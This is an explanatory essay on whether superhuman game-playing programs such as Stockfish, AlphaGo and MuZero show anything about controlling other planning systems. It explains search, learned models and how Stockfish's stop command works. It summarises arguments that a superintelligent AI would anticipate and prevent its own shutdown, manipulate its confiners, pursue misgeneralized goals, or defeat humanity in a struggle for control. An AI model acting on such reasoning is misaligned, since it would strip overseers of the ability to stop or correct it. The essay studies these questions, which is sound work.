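# What Superhuman Game-Playing AIs Show About the Safety of Other Planning Systems

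## The systems, the argument and what "controllable" means

Computers have beaten the best human players at checkers, chess, Go and poker. The programs that did this are planning systems, which choose an action by comparing its predicted consequences with those of the alternatives. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue defeated the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. AlphaGo, from the AI company DeepMind, beat the Go master Lee Sedol by four games to one in 2016, and Pluribus, a program from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Facebook, beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019. Stockfish, a chess program that is free to download, is far stronger than Deep Blue was. All of these programs are superhuman, meaning that they are stronger than the best people in ordinary play, but not necessarily perfect or unbeatable.

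People have used superhuman game-playing programs for years, and none is known to have escaped its operators' control. Whether we can infer anything from that about other planning systems depends on how these programs work, what counts as control, and how closely the other systems resemble them.

### How a planning system picks a move

A small, simple form of the game Nim is enough to show the parts. Two players start with a pile of four stones and take turns removing one or two. Whoever takes the last stone wins.

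Only five different games are possible from this start. They form a game tree, with the starting pile at the top, a branch for every legal move, and the finished games at the tips. Search means exploring that tree step by step before the program commits to a move. Suppose the program goes first. If it takes two stones, the opponent takes the remaining two and wins. If it takes one, three remain. The opponent can then leave two stones or one, and in either case the program takes the rest and wins. So the program takes one. At each of the opponent's turns, the search allows for the reply that is worst for the program, so the choice does not depend on the opponent making a mistake.

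A computer can go through all 255,168 possible games of noughts and crosses, but chess and Go have too many lines of play for any computer to follow each one to the end. A typical chess position offers about 35 legal moves and a typical Go position about 250, so looking four moves ahead means roughly 1.5 million sequences in chess and 3.9 billion in Go. The program therefore has to stop before the end of the game and estimate how good the position is for the player. This estimate, a single number, is called the evaluation.

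A person could write the evaluation for the stone game by hand. A pile divisible by three is bad for the player whose turn it is, and any other pile is good. With 100 stones left, a program using this rule takes one, leaving 99, and doesn't need to look further ahead. This rule is always right, but nobody knows a practical one for chess or Go that is, so evaluations in those games are estimates that can be wrong.

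A program can also learn its evaluation through self-play, meaning games against copies of itself. It starts with a table of its estimated chance of winning after leaving each possible pile. Leaving no stones wins, so that entry is 1. Every other entry starts at 0.5, an even chance. The program plays both sides, always choosing the move with the highest number, and after each game it shifts the numbers halfway towards the game's result.

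In the first game, say, the program leaves two stones and its copy takes both, so the entry for leaving two drops from 0.5 to 0.25. In the second game the program leaves three. The copy avoids leaving two, because that entry is now low, and leaves one. This loses immediately, so the entry for leaving one also falls to 0.25. Since that entry is the copy's chance of winning after its reply, the program's chance after leaving three is 0.75, and the entry for leaving three moves halfway from 0.5 to 0.75, reaching 0.625. After two games the table favors the correct first move, though nobody supplied the rule about dividing by three.

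For chess or Go the table would be impossibly large, so a neural network replaces it and estimates the number for new positions. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025) attributes AlphaGo's superhuman play to this kind of training. A program that only imitates expert games can learn to play like the best humans, but the rules of Go can generate an endless supply of games to train on that no human has played. The paper also notes that a trained network may propose a good move instantly, without any search. It calls this implicit planning, and uses explicit planning to mean that the program considers different paths before it acts.

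The last part, and the easiest to overlook, is the action set, which is everything a program is able to output. In the stone game, the program can output only "take one" or "take two". It cannot take three, pass, or send its opponent a message. For Deep Blue and AlphaGo, the action set was the legal moves of one game. *Smart Machines Are Not a Threat to Humanity*, in Communications of the ACM, notes that both needed a human to move the pieces on the physical board.

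### Where the predictions come from

To search, a system needs an environment model, which predicts what follows an action. In the stone game, the model is subtraction (four stones minus one leaves three). In Go, according to Bengio and colleagues, it is about one page of code containing nine rules. This code perfectly predicts how any move will change the board, but computing perfect play is still infeasible. Choosing what to do in an environment can therefore be far harder than predicting how it will respond.

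Many researchers now call the same thing a "world model." Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, describes it as a system that takes the current state of the world and an imagined action and predicts the resulting state. He says a program can use such a system to plan (quoted in Brown University, 2026). Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said in IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI* that AI has been using world models since the 1950s.

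Deep Blue, AlphaGo and Stockfish all received the rules of their game from their programmers. That approach does not work for a robot or a factory, since nobody can write down the complete rules of a factory. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) presented MuZero, a program that learns its model of the environment from experience. MuZero matched the strength of its predecessor AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) without being given the rules, which AlphaZero had. MuZero's model does not have to resemble a board, because its training only requires it to predict three things that the search needs: which move to play, who is likely to win, and any points scored along the way.

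Unlike subtraction, a learned model can give wrong results. For example, a stone-game program that has seen only small piles may learn a slightly false idea of what happens to large ones. Its search may then find a plan that looks brilliant but works only in the false version of the game. Bengio and colleagues call such finds "false treasures" and note that planning makes the problem worse, because searching for the best outcome tends to lead to places where the model is too optimistic.

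A language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots and most AI agents, is different from both sorts of planner. It is first trained to predict text, and in the process it learns a great deal about how the world works. Bengio and colleagues still do not count it as model-based, because it does not keep its knowledge of causes and effects separate from the machinery that produces answers. A chess program prefers winning to losing because its programmers scored the outcomes that way. In their view, a language model trained only on text has no such preference, and acquires something like one through later training on instructions and human ratings, or from a goal that someone writes into its prompt. A language model can write a plan as text and, with the right software attached, carry it out, but it need not search explicitly over predicted states, and no single line of code defines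 what counts as winning.

### Four questions about control

People who disagree about whether AI is controllable sometimes mean different things by the word. "Controllable" can mean that people can stop a system, that they can limit what it does, that it pursues what they intended, or that they can foresee how it will fail. A system may do well on one of these criteria and badly on another, so each needs to be assessed separately in each case.

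The survey *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) treats switch-off mechanisms and confinement as the two primary ways to keep an AI system under control, and these correspond to stopping and limiting. Anyone can close a chess program's window to stop it, then change the program and start it again. Whether a system can be stopped also depends on whether it has any action that would interfere with the person stopping it, and whether its planning would ever favor that action. A program whose only actions are "take one" and "take two" has no way to interfere.

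A system can be limited in the actions it can take, the subjects it knows about, or how far ahead it plans. Bengio and colleagues discuss all three as ways to reduce risk. They also warn that a program confined to an isolated computer still has some influence on the world as long as it can interact with its human operators. The survey also lists manipulation of the people in charge as a weakness of confinement, along with information about the outside world leaking in.

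Whether a system pursues what people intended depends on its objective, not on how well it plays. Suppose the programmer of the stone game mistakenly scores taking the last stone as a loss. The search will work flawlessly and steer the program towards defeat. In a real game, such a mistake shows up within minutes. Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, argues that outside games the mistake is close to unavoidable, because people cannot state completely and correctly what they want, and a machine with a fixed objective will pursue the faulty version. A subtler possibility is what researchers call goal misgeneralization. The programmers specify the goal correctly and the system behaves well throughout training and testing, but it has learned a different goal that only looked the same in the situations it met.

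The remaining question, whether people can foresee failures, is harder to define for superhuman systems. Nobody can predict every move of a program that plays better than any human, because a person who could would play just as well, but people can predict with great confidence that the program will win. To control it, its operators need to know in advance where it will go wrong. They can check all five possible games in the stone pile, but in chess they can only test samples and reason about the rest. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that every safety method formalized enough to be checked for vulnerabilities has them, and that people cannot permanently control systems more intelligent than themselves.

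### The argument from the game players

The argument under test has three premises:

1. Programs such as Stockfish, AlphaGo and Pluribus plan at a superhuman level.
2. They have run for years without anyone losing control of them.
3. A new planning system is like them in the respects that matter for control.

The argument's conclusion is that the new system will be controllable too. The first premise rests on match results. The second rests on the programs' operating record, including how long they ran, under what conditions, and with what failures. The third is a comparison that has to be made again for every new system. Whether the argument holds matters now because companies are again trying to build general systems with the methods used for game-playing programs.

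Few people have defended the argument in exactly this form. Russell reports a cruder, related argument that superhuman AI is nothing to worry about because calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and did not take over the world. He lists it among arguments he has read or heard at conferences, attributes it to nobody in particular, and thinks it hardly merits a reply.

Among named writers, the philosopher Maarten Boudry comes closest to making this argument. He criticizes the idea of instrumental goals, which a system pursues because they help it reach some other goal. Staying switched on is one example, and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro imagined a chess robot that resists being unplugged for that reason. In *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don’t)*, Boudry (2026) replies that no chess engine will resist shutdown, even when it is about to deliver checkmate. He writes that a chess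 program has a goal only in a loose sense, one that is "boxed into one particular game" or even one particular move. He concludes that future AIs need not resist shutdown either, provided that people give them goals that are conditional and limited in time. He makes an exception for systems that reproduce and compete without human supervision, which he expects to fight for survival. His case rests on the kind of goal a chess program has, not on how many years chess programs have run.

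LeCun holds something like the argument's conclusion, but he does not base it on game-playing programs. LeCun (2024), then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote in slides for a talk at Harvard that he wants future machines to learn world models, plan to fulfill an objective, and be "controllable & safe" by design rather than by fine-tuning (extra training that adjusts the behavior of a finished model). He said in a Paris talk, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, that language models currently rely on fine-tuning for this. His confidence comes from the architecture he proposes. Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator*, an earlier article by LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, also mentions no game programs. It argues that animals evolved a drive to survive and dominate, but that AI systems did not evolve and intelligence alone does not produce the drive.

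Others discuss the game players and find them reassuring because they are narrow. The opinion piece in Communications of the ACM points out that Deep Blue could only play chess and AlphaGo could only play Go. Its author expects AI to keep producing systems that are brilliant in one area and useless elsewhere, and thinks the real danger is that people will trust them outside their specialty, for instance when a medical program is used on a patient whose disease it cannot diagnose. This argument rests on what the programs cannot do, and a record of how they behaved in operation would be a different kind of evidence.

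On the other side of the debate, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) cites the same programs to show how briefly machines may stay at the human level. MIRI is a research organization that expects superhuman AI built with anything like current methods to lead to human extinction. Its *The Problem* (2024) says that within about a year, Go programs went from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo that had no access to human games, started with no knowledge of Go and surpassed every human player in three days. Nautilus' *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* compares earlier chess programs, which took 40 years to get from amateur play to the superhuman level, with AlphaZero, which learned chess from scratch and passed both the best humans and the best traditional programs in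 less time than a professional takes to play two games.

MIRI's argument is about how quickly the programs became strong, and the argument for controllability is about how they behaved once they were strong, so a person could accept both. The two arguments both bear on whether people could switch such a system off. Russell says that "we can always just switch it off" is perhaps the most common reply to worries about AI. He answers that switching off a superintelligent machine would be no easier than beating AlphaGo by just putting stones on the right squares. He thinks such a machine would already have considered the switch and taken steps to prevent its use, since it cannot achieve its objective once it is off. An essay on the blog Windows on Theory objects to picturing the matter as a battle that the side with superior abilities must win, because humans, unlike players in a chess game,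 can and will use all the tools they have.

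## Stockfish: an open chess engine in constant public use

Stockfish is a free chess engine, a program that chooses moves but relies on other software to display the board. Volunteers have developed it since 2008, and anyone may read and change its code. In announcing version 18, the Stockfish team described the program as stronger than any human even on old or cheap computers. On the fastest machines, it can search over 500 million positions per second. The developers publish their bug fixes as well as their releases, so anyone can inspect much of the program's operating record.

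### How Stockfish chooses a move

In the stone game, the search allowed for the reply that was worst for the program at every opponent's turn, a rule called minimax. Suppose the program can play A, B or C, and the opponent has three replies to each. The numbers below are evaluations of the resulting positions.

| Program's move | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 | 8 | 3 |
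| B | 2 | not examined | not examined | 2 or less |
| C | 7 | 4 | 6 | 4 |

Minimax picks C, the move with the best worst case. The search finds it with only seven of the nine evaluations. Examining A shows that it guarantees at least 3. The first reply to B limits B to at most 2, so B is worse than A regardless of the other two replies, and the search skips them.

This shortcut is called alpha-beta pruning. Alpha is the score the program has already secured (3, after A), and beta is the score the opponent can already hold it to (2, in B). The program stops searching a branch once alpha is at least as high as beta. It still makes the same final choice as it would with all nine evaluations.

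This saves more work when the search tries better moves first. If the search had started with C, six evaluations would have been enough. Of the roughly 1.5 million four-move sequences from a typical chess position, alpha-beta needs to evaluate only 2,449 if it always tries the best move first. The 2025 version of Stockfish gets close to this order by searching one move deep, then two, then three, and moving the best candidate so far to the front each time. It also uses rules of thumb to skip lines that look poor or search them less deeply, but unlike alpha-beta, these rules can discard the best move.

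A small neural network evaluates the positions where the search ends. Before 2020, Stockfish used a formula that experts wrote by hand from chess concepts and tuned with test games. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* describes the replacement, an "efficiently updatable neural network" that the developers trained on the evaluations of millions of positions. Most moves change only one or two pieces, so the program can update the network's calculation instead of repeating it, which makes the network fast enough for an ordinary processor. Stockfish 12, the first release with the network, typically won at least ten times as many pairs of games as it lost against version 11. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, the hand-written formula was completely removed in version 16, in June 2023.

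Stockfish scales the evaluation it shows users according to the chance of winning. Its source code estimates that chance as 1/(1 + e^((a − v)/b)), where v is the internal evaluation and a and b depend on how many pieces are left. The program displays v divided by a, so a score of +1.00 means a 50% chance of winning, with draws and losses making up the rest. The developers fitted this formula to games that Stockfish played against itself.

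The Stockfish team announced version 19 in 2026. It gains up to 44 Elo points over version 18, and a 44-point lead predicts a score of about 56%. The release has a new network design, SFNNv16, and drops a second, smaller network that had performed poorly in some positions. The developers trained the new network on hundreds of billions of positions, all rescored with a strong network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modeled on AlphaZero, which beat an earlier Stockfish in a match in 2017. Much of Stockfish's evaluation therefore imitates another program's, and nobody can read it the way a chess player could read the old formula.

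### How the developers accept changes

A change to Stockfish normally has to pass tests on Fishtest, a system that runs on volunteers' computers. The changed version plays the current one in pairs of games. Stockfish's *Statistical Methods and Algorithms in Fishtest* explains that each pair has five possible results, from two losses to two wins, and that counting results by pair takes far fewer games than counting the wins, draws and losses of individual games.

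The test has no fixed number of games. It compares two hypotheses about how a change affects the engine's strength and ends when the results are about 19 times as probable under one as under the other. For example, Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20250224-1815* (2025) records a bug fix that was tested only to check that it did not weaken the engine. The hypotheses were that the fix lost 1.75 points or gained 0.25, on a version of the Elo scale adjusted for such tests. It passed after 136,832 games, with 35,625 wins, 35,518 losses and the rest draws. New networks have to pass twice, first in fast games and then in slower ones.

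This is a demanding test of playing strength, but it tests little else. The bug fixed in the example could not occur on Fishtest.

### What the user can limit

Other programs drive Stockfish through the Universal Chess Interface (UCI), a set of plain text commands. A person can also type them into a terminal. Stockfish's *UCI & Commands* lists these controls, among others:

| Command or setting | Effect |
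|---|---|
| `stop` | Ends the search as soon as possible; Stockfish then prints its move |
| `quit` | Closes the program as soon as possible |
| `go movetime 1000` | Searches for about 1,000 milliseconds |
| `go depth 20` | Ends the search at depth 20, counting each side's move separately |
| `go nodes 1000` | Ends the search after about 1,000 positions |
| `go infinite` | Searches until the user sends `stop` |
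| `searchmoves` | Restricts the search to the first moves that the user lists |
| `Skill Level` | Weakens play on a scale from 20 (full strength) down to 0 |
| `UCI_LimitStrength` and `UCI_Elo` | Aim for a chosen rating between 1320 and 3190 |

A user can combine the limits on time, depth and positions, and the search ends when it reaches any one of them. With the strength settings, Stockfish still searches for good moves and keeps at least four candidates, but then sometimes plays a worse one on purpose. The program underneath is still strong, and the user can remove the handicap with one command.

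The program driving Stockfish can also stop it from outside the engine. If Stockfish does not respond to the first UCI command within a certain time, the program kills the process through the operating system.

### Where a stop command acts

Stockfish reads commands while it searches. In the 2025 code, `stop` and `quit` call the same function, which sets a flag that all parts of the search can read. Stockfish treats the end of its input as `quit`, so it also closes when the software controlling it exits.

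The search function checks the flag at each new position, before the ordinary evaluation. If the flag is set, the function returns a dummy score, normally a draw, and the search unwinds to the position where it began. The loop that would have searched one move deeper also ends. Because Stockfish has already completed shallower searches, it usually has a reasonable move ready to print.

The program never compares stopping with continuing. Its game tree contains only chess moves, so no line of play includes someone typing `stop`. The evaluation plays no part in carrying out the command, so the developers didn't weaken the command when they replaced a readable formula with a neural network. Boudry's remark that a chess engine will not resist shutdown just before checkmate follows directly from this code.

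The evaluation does affect how long Stockfish thinks when it manages its own clock. If its score is falling, the 2025 code can multiply the planned thinking time by up to about 1.7. Other factors lengthen or shorten it, and a fixed maximum is supposed to cap the result. In a game at TCEC, a championship for chess engines, the cap failed and Stockfish lost on time. Next Chess Move gives developer Joost VandeVondele's explanation that slow access to files of solved endgames had held up the search, so it did not get through enough positions to trigger its regular clock check. Meanwhile, the planned time had grown beyond the maximum. In February 2025, he changed the code to compare the time used with the maximum after every round of deepening.

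Other limits have had faults too. In an example from the documentation, a search with a limit of 1,000 positions ends after 1,003. The contributor xu-shawn traced such overshoots to code that kept counting after time had run out. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260904-1042* (2026) includes a bug fix for a setting that gives Stockfish a budget of positions for a whole game. Before the fix, when the budget reached zero, the next move triggered an invalid calculation with unpredictable results. According to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260228-1055* (2026), some parts of an interrupted search could also report an unproven forced loss.

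These are ordinary programming errors, and none of them gave Stockfish a new kind of action. They show that a documented limit is reliable only if the code checks it correctly. A few extra positions do not matter in chess, but the same error could matter in a program that controls a machine.

Version 19 added a stricter rule for bad input. If Stockfish receives an invalid board position or command, it prints a critical error with the reason and immediately ends its process. The 2025 code printed a message after an unknown command and kept running. Under the new rule, a user can lose an analysis in progress, but the engine won't continue from an invalid position. This is also an example of a superhuman planner shutting itself down because its programmers wrote code that makes it do so.

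### Crashes, fortresses and the limits of its strength

Stockfish's release notes record other faults going back many years. Early versions crashed when they analyzed several lines at once or ran on many processor threads, and one sometimes moved instantly without analyzing the position. Version 18 fixed a rare error in recognizing repeated positions. Damaged endgame files can still crash the program.

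Its misjudgments of positions are more interesting, because the program runs normally while making them. The best-known kind involves fortresses, positions in which the weaker side cannot win but the stronger side cannot break through. The essay *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* shows one in which White's extra pieces can achieve nothing while Black moves the king back and forth. A beginner can see that the game is a draw, but Stockfish evaluates White as clearly winning until its search reaches the point where the fifty-move rule applies. That rule allows a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move.

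The writer also describes a puzzle that two people judged to be a draw because of a fortress. Stockfish's evaluation favored one side at first, but it dropped to a draw when they played through the engine's suggested line. According to the essay, Leela does no better on such positions.

The essay argues from this that Stockfish beats humans even though it does not understand every position better than they do. It puts Stockfish's rating at 3700 and the human record at 2882, a gap at which the human should score about one point in a hundred games. The two ratings come from separate pools of players, so the exact odds are doubtful, but Stockfish is clearly stronger. The essay extends the point to AI in general, arguing that a system could defeat humanity in a struggle for control while still failing at some tasks that people find easy.

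One commenter replied that the weakness reflects the developers' priorities more than the nature of engines. Fortresses are rare, and code to detect them has not added enough strength on Fishtest to justify the complexity. Someone could probably build a slightly weaker Stockfish without the problem. The writer accepted that but thought the flaw went deeper, because the engine evaluates a position piecemeal rather than as a whole. Humans can solve some composed puzzles that run for a couple of hundred moves by noticing that every move is forced, while the computer fails because there are too many branches to search. Another commenter was unconvinced and thought the title was an overstatement.

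The commenter's explanation has some support from version 18, whose developers say it evaluates fortresses significantly better than earlier versions. But the essay's main point does not depend on whether the flaw is permanent. A weakness helps an opponent only if the opponent can reach a position that exposes it, and people playing Stockfish are usually lost long before they can build a fortress. The argument is much weaker when extended from chess to a struggle for control, because it assumes that people would have to compete with the system where it is stronger. It helps controllability that this weakness is well known, because users can distrust the evaluation when they see a fortress.

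### Cheating

Chess engines cause harm mainly when people use them to cheat. A cheater has every control in the table above. The engine does what the cheater intends, and the opponent has no command to stop it. The strength settings may even help the cheater, since weaker moves can look more human.

Chess.com, the largest chess site, closed 148,623 accounts for fair-play violations in June 2026, according to its monthly update *Bears, Bullet, Brilliant* (2026). Eighteen belonged to titled players, who hold official ranks such as grandmaster. *Fair Play Update* (2026) put January's closures at about 152,000, or 0.52% of active users. *Chess.com Month In Review* (2019) reported 6,071 closures for November 2019. The site has grown a great deal since then and may also catch a larger share of cheaters, so the increase does not measure how much more people cheat. The totals also do not separate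 Stockfish from other engines, or engine use from other violations.

Catching cheaters by their moves is difficult. Chess.com studied a year of Titled Tuesday, its online tournament for titled players, and identified 674 players who had done better than expected at least once. *Fair Play Team Estimates Cheating Rate In Titled Tuesday* reports that the site eventually closed the accounts of 3.6% of them for cheating in the event, compared with 0.7% of the other 3,666 players. That is about 24 and 26 people, so roughly half of the players caught had never done better than expected.

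A careful cheater needs very little help. *Testing Rationale and Methodology*, which discusses statistical tests for cheating, describes a player who signals to an accomplice at one critical moment and learns only whether a move works. So few assisted moves provide little evidence for a statistical test.

Organizers therefore now monitor the players. Chess.com made its monitoring software, Proctor, mandatory in prize events from September 2025, and its *Fair Play Update* (2025) reported significantly fewer cases in those events afterwards. In over-the-board chess, according to ChessBase's *FIDE announces final decision on Shevchenko's case* (2025), the grandmaster Kirill Shevchenko came under suspicion at a Spanish team event in 2024 after repeatedly visiting the same toilet cubicle, where phones were later found. He admitted hiding a phone but denied using an engine, according to TarjeiJS's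 *Kirill Shevchenko Receives 3-Year Ban For Cheating Incident, Admits to Hiding Phone*. The international chess federation, FIDE (2025), banned him for three years, with one year suspended, and revoked his grandmaster title.

Stockfish's developers can do little about how people use it. They cannot recall or switch off a downloaded copy, and their license lets anyone run the program for any purpose, with conditions only for people who distribute it. They enforced those conditions by suing the software company ChessBase in Munich over repeated copyright violations, and the two sides later settled. Users therefore have almost complete control over the program, while society has to rely on bans, monitoring and the courts, which act on people rather than on the program.

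Even with those measures, honest players can still come under suspicion. The former world champion Vladimir Kramnik publicly accused several players of cheating, including the late American grandmaster Daniel Naroditsky, who denied it. Brown (2026), in *Chess federation suspends former world champion*, quotes Naroditsky as saying that since then, "if I start doing well, people assume the worst of intentions." In July 2026 FIDE's ethics commission ruled that Kramnik had made such allegations without adequate evidence. He received a two-year ban, with the second year suspended, and twelve months of unpaid service to the chess community (ChessBase, *FIDE Ethics & Disciplinary Commission issues a decision*, 2026). Kramnik said he would appeal.

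## AlphaGo and its successors: from one match to learned models

Stockfish examines hundreds of millions of positions per second and does little work on each. That approach failed in Go, which has far more legal moves per position and no good hand-written evaluation function. AlphaGo examined far fewer positions and used neural networks to choose them. DeepMind entered it in a few matches over about twenty months and then retired it, so outsiders know much less about its behavior than about Stockfish's.

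### Two networks and a search

Given a position, AlphaGo's policy network estimates how likely a strong player is to choose each legal move, and its value network estimates who will win. Silver and Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo*, explain that the policy network narrows the search to promising moves and the value network shortens it by evaluating positions.

DeepMind first trained the policy network on 30 million moves by human experts, until it predicted the expert's move 57% of the time. The network then improved by playing against itself, and DeepMind used self-play games to train the value network. Even without search, the policy network could beat the best earlier Go programs. The full system, running on a single machine, won all but one of 500 games against them.

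The search method, Monte Carlo tree search, builds the game tree through thousands of simulated look-aheads. Each look-ahead has four steps:

1. The program starts at the current position and follows the tree it has built so far, using a formula to pick a move at each position.
2. When it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, it adds the position, and the policy network assigns probabilities to the moves there.
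3. It evaluates the new position. AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the result of a rollout, a fast and partly random game played to the end.
4. It carries the result back along the path and updates the average value and the visit count of every move on it.

When its thinking time runs out, the program plays the move it has visited most often.

The tutorial *AlphaGo: Everything You Have Learned, Assembled* writes out the formula for the first step. In slightly simpler notation, the program picks the move *a* with the highest value of

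Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a))

Here Q(a) is the average result of the look-aheads that have gone through the move, P(a) is its probability from the policy network, and N(a) is its number of visits. N is the total number of visits to all moves in that position, and c is a constant that the developers choose. Everything after the plus sign is an exploration bonus, which is large for a likely move that the search has rarely tried and shrinks as that move's visits add up.

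Suppose a position has only two moves, the search has visited them 400 times in total, and c is 1. The square root of 400 is 20.

| Move | Average result (Q) | Probability (P) | Visits | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.6 | 320 | 0.6 × 20 / 321 = 0.037 | 0.587 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.4 | 80 | 0.4 × 20 / 81 = 0.099 | 0.599 |

The search tries B next, although A has done better so far. If B keeps averaging 0.50, after 12 more visits its bonus will be too small to make up for its lower average, and the search will go back to A. If B's average rises, it may end up as the most visited move.

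Alpha-beta pruning, a shortcut Stockfish uses, skips only moves that cannot change the final choice. The policy network offers no such guarantee, because the search may barely explore the opponent's best reply if the network gives it a very low probability.

### What each successor did without

AlphaGo Zero, from 2017, trained without human games. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, describe a cycle in which the program starts from random play and plays itself, using its network and search together. Training then adjusts the network to predict the moves and winners of those games, which makes the next round of searching stronger. AlphaGo Zero also merged the two networks into one and dropped the rollouts. In three days of training, it played 4.9 million games against itself, according to the team's paper in Nature. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version that had played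 Lee Sedol. A larger version trained for 40 days and 29 million games, then beat the strongest earlier AlphaGo by 89 games to 11.

AlphaZero's predecessors played only Go, but AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go with the same algorithm, though DeepMind trained a separate network for each game and still supplied the rules. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) contrasts it with the leading chess programs of the time, whose evaluations human experts had refined over decades. In the team's longer account, published in Science in 2018, AlphaZero played 1,000 games against Stockfish, winning 155, losing 6 and drawing the rest. It searched about 60,000 positions per second, a thousandth as many as Stockfish.

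MuZero does not use the rules of the game inside its search. One part of its network turns the board into a set of numbers. A second part takes those numbers and a possible move, and predicts the numbers that will follow. A third part uses the numbers to estimate the policy and value, so the search can run without going back to the real board.

MuZero's developers still gave it some of the rules, however. Schrittwieser and colleagues explain that the program receives the list of legal moves for the actual position and can choose only from that list. Further down the search tree, nothing blocks illegal moves, but the network learns to give them low probabilities because they never occur in its training games. This distinction is important for control because the limit on what MuZero can output does not depend on what it has learned. With a badly wrong model of chess, it would play terrible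 but legal moves.

### The matches against people

The table gives AlphaGo's record against professional players, excluding two exhibition games from 2017 in which people played in teams.

| Date | Opponent | Setting | AlphaGo's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | Fan Hui, European champion | DeepMind's London office, behind closed doors | 5–0 in formal games, 3–2 in informal ones |
| March 2016 | Lee Sedol, winner of 18 world titles | Seoul, broadcast live | 4–1 |
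| December 2016 to January 2017 | Leading professionals | Fast online games, under the account names Magister and Master | 60–0 |
| May 2017 | Ke Jie, ranked first in the world | Wuzhen, China | 3–0 |

AlphaGo lost three of these 78 games. Accounts of the program rarely mention Fan's two wins, but *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (Brundage, 2016) does, and adds that those games allowed less time per move.

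People supervised the main matches closely. A member of DeepMind's team placed AlphaGo's stones on the board in Seoul, while engineers followed the program's estimates. The online games were less formal, and DeepMind did not confirm who was behind the account until the end of the series.

After the match with Ke, DeepMind retired AlphaGo from competition, which it could do because the program ran on the company's own computers and nobody else had a copy. Controlling the hardware also let the company limit the program's strength. Brundage points out that adding processors was enough to lift AlphaGo from amateur to professional level, and that the largest version in DeepMind's tests used 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors. Stockfish's developers have no comparable control over downloaded copies. But retiring AlphaGo did not withdraw its methods, which DeepMind had published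 and other programmers soon used to build strong programs of their own, including Leela Chess Zero.

In its first three days, AlphaGo Zero played over 60,000 times as many games against itself as AlphaGo ever played against professionals. These private games add less to the operating record than one might expect from their number. The software ran for millions of games in a data center without known trouble, but it always played against itself, and nobody was looking for a weakness or trying to interrupt it when that would conflict with its objective. If both sides misjudge a position in the same way, the mistake can go unpunished and training may not correct it. Researchers later found serious blunders of this kind in KataGo, a Go program built on the same methods.

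### Winning by a little

AlphaGo was trained to win, and a win by half a point counted as much as a win by fifty. In the match against Lee, White received 7.5 points as compensation for moving second, so draws were practically impossible.

Suppose that AlphaGo is playing Black and is choosing between a safe move and an ambitious one:

| Move | If it wins | If it loses | Chance of winning | Average margin |
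|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | by 1.5 points | by 2.5 points | 95% | +1.3 |
| Ambitious | by 19.5 points | by 10.5 points | 80% | +13.5 |

The safe move looks slack to a spectator counting territory, and a program that maximized the margin would play the ambitious one instead. AlphaGo would play the safe move, giving up about 12 points on average to raise its chance of winning by 15 percentage points.

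Something like this happened in game 5 against Lee. In *Challenge Match*, a commentary he wrote after he began working with DeepMind, Fan describes how Lee threatened AlphaGo's territory in the center at move 91. The program made some exchanges elsewhere and then a solid, modest jump, rather than defending the territory. Fan took this to mean that it was very optimistic. Its estimated chance of winning was 84% just before Lee's move and 86% soon afterwards.

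Yudkowsky (2016), a co-founder of MIRI, used this trait in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* to explain why professional commentators had found the first two games so even. He suggested that Lee's chances were steadily shrinking while the visible score stayed close. People had expected a much stronger player to build up a large lead, but AlphaGo's objective did not include gaining territory, and the best way to win turned out not to require a large lead.

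In playing this way, AlphaGo did what DeepMind wanted, which was to win. The rules of Go don't reward a larger margin, so anyone who wants one has to put it into the objective. But this way of playing made the program harder to supervise, because people could no longer tell from the score on the board how the game was going. Yudkowsky cautioned that AlphaGo was probably not hiding its strength on purpose, since it had trained against itself and most likely had no model of human opponents.

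### Game 4

Lee had already lost the match before the fourth game on March 13. According to the British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match*, the first 11 moves were the same as in game 2. AlphaGo, playing Black, then built up a large area in the center, and Lee looked for a way to break it apart.

He found one at move 78. DeepMind puts the chance of anyone playing that move at 1 in 10,000, the same figure it gives for move 37 of game 2, AlphaGo's most famous surprise. Under the selection formula with c at 1, an untried move with that probability gets a bonus of 0.0001 × 100 = 0.01 once the search has visited the position 10,000 times. A reply with a probability of 0.5 gets the same bonus even after the search has tried it 5,000 times. The formula therefore does little to steer the search toward the unlikely move.

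AlphaGo made a mistake at move 79. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, wrote during the game that the program "thought" it was doing well and only came to a "realisation" at move 87. WGBH's *After three losses master go player scores a win against computer* (2016) reports that he then explained he just meant the output of the value network. That output was about 70% at move 79 and dropped sharply at move 87.

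From then on, AlphaGo made strange moves that lost points. Its objective partly explains them. Once every move seems to lose, giving up ten more points makes no difference to the objective, and a trick that works only if the opponent blunders may get a slightly higher estimated chance of winning than a sensible move. Lee was short of time but answered accurately. AlphaGo resigned after 180 moves, according to the game-by-game record in *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016).

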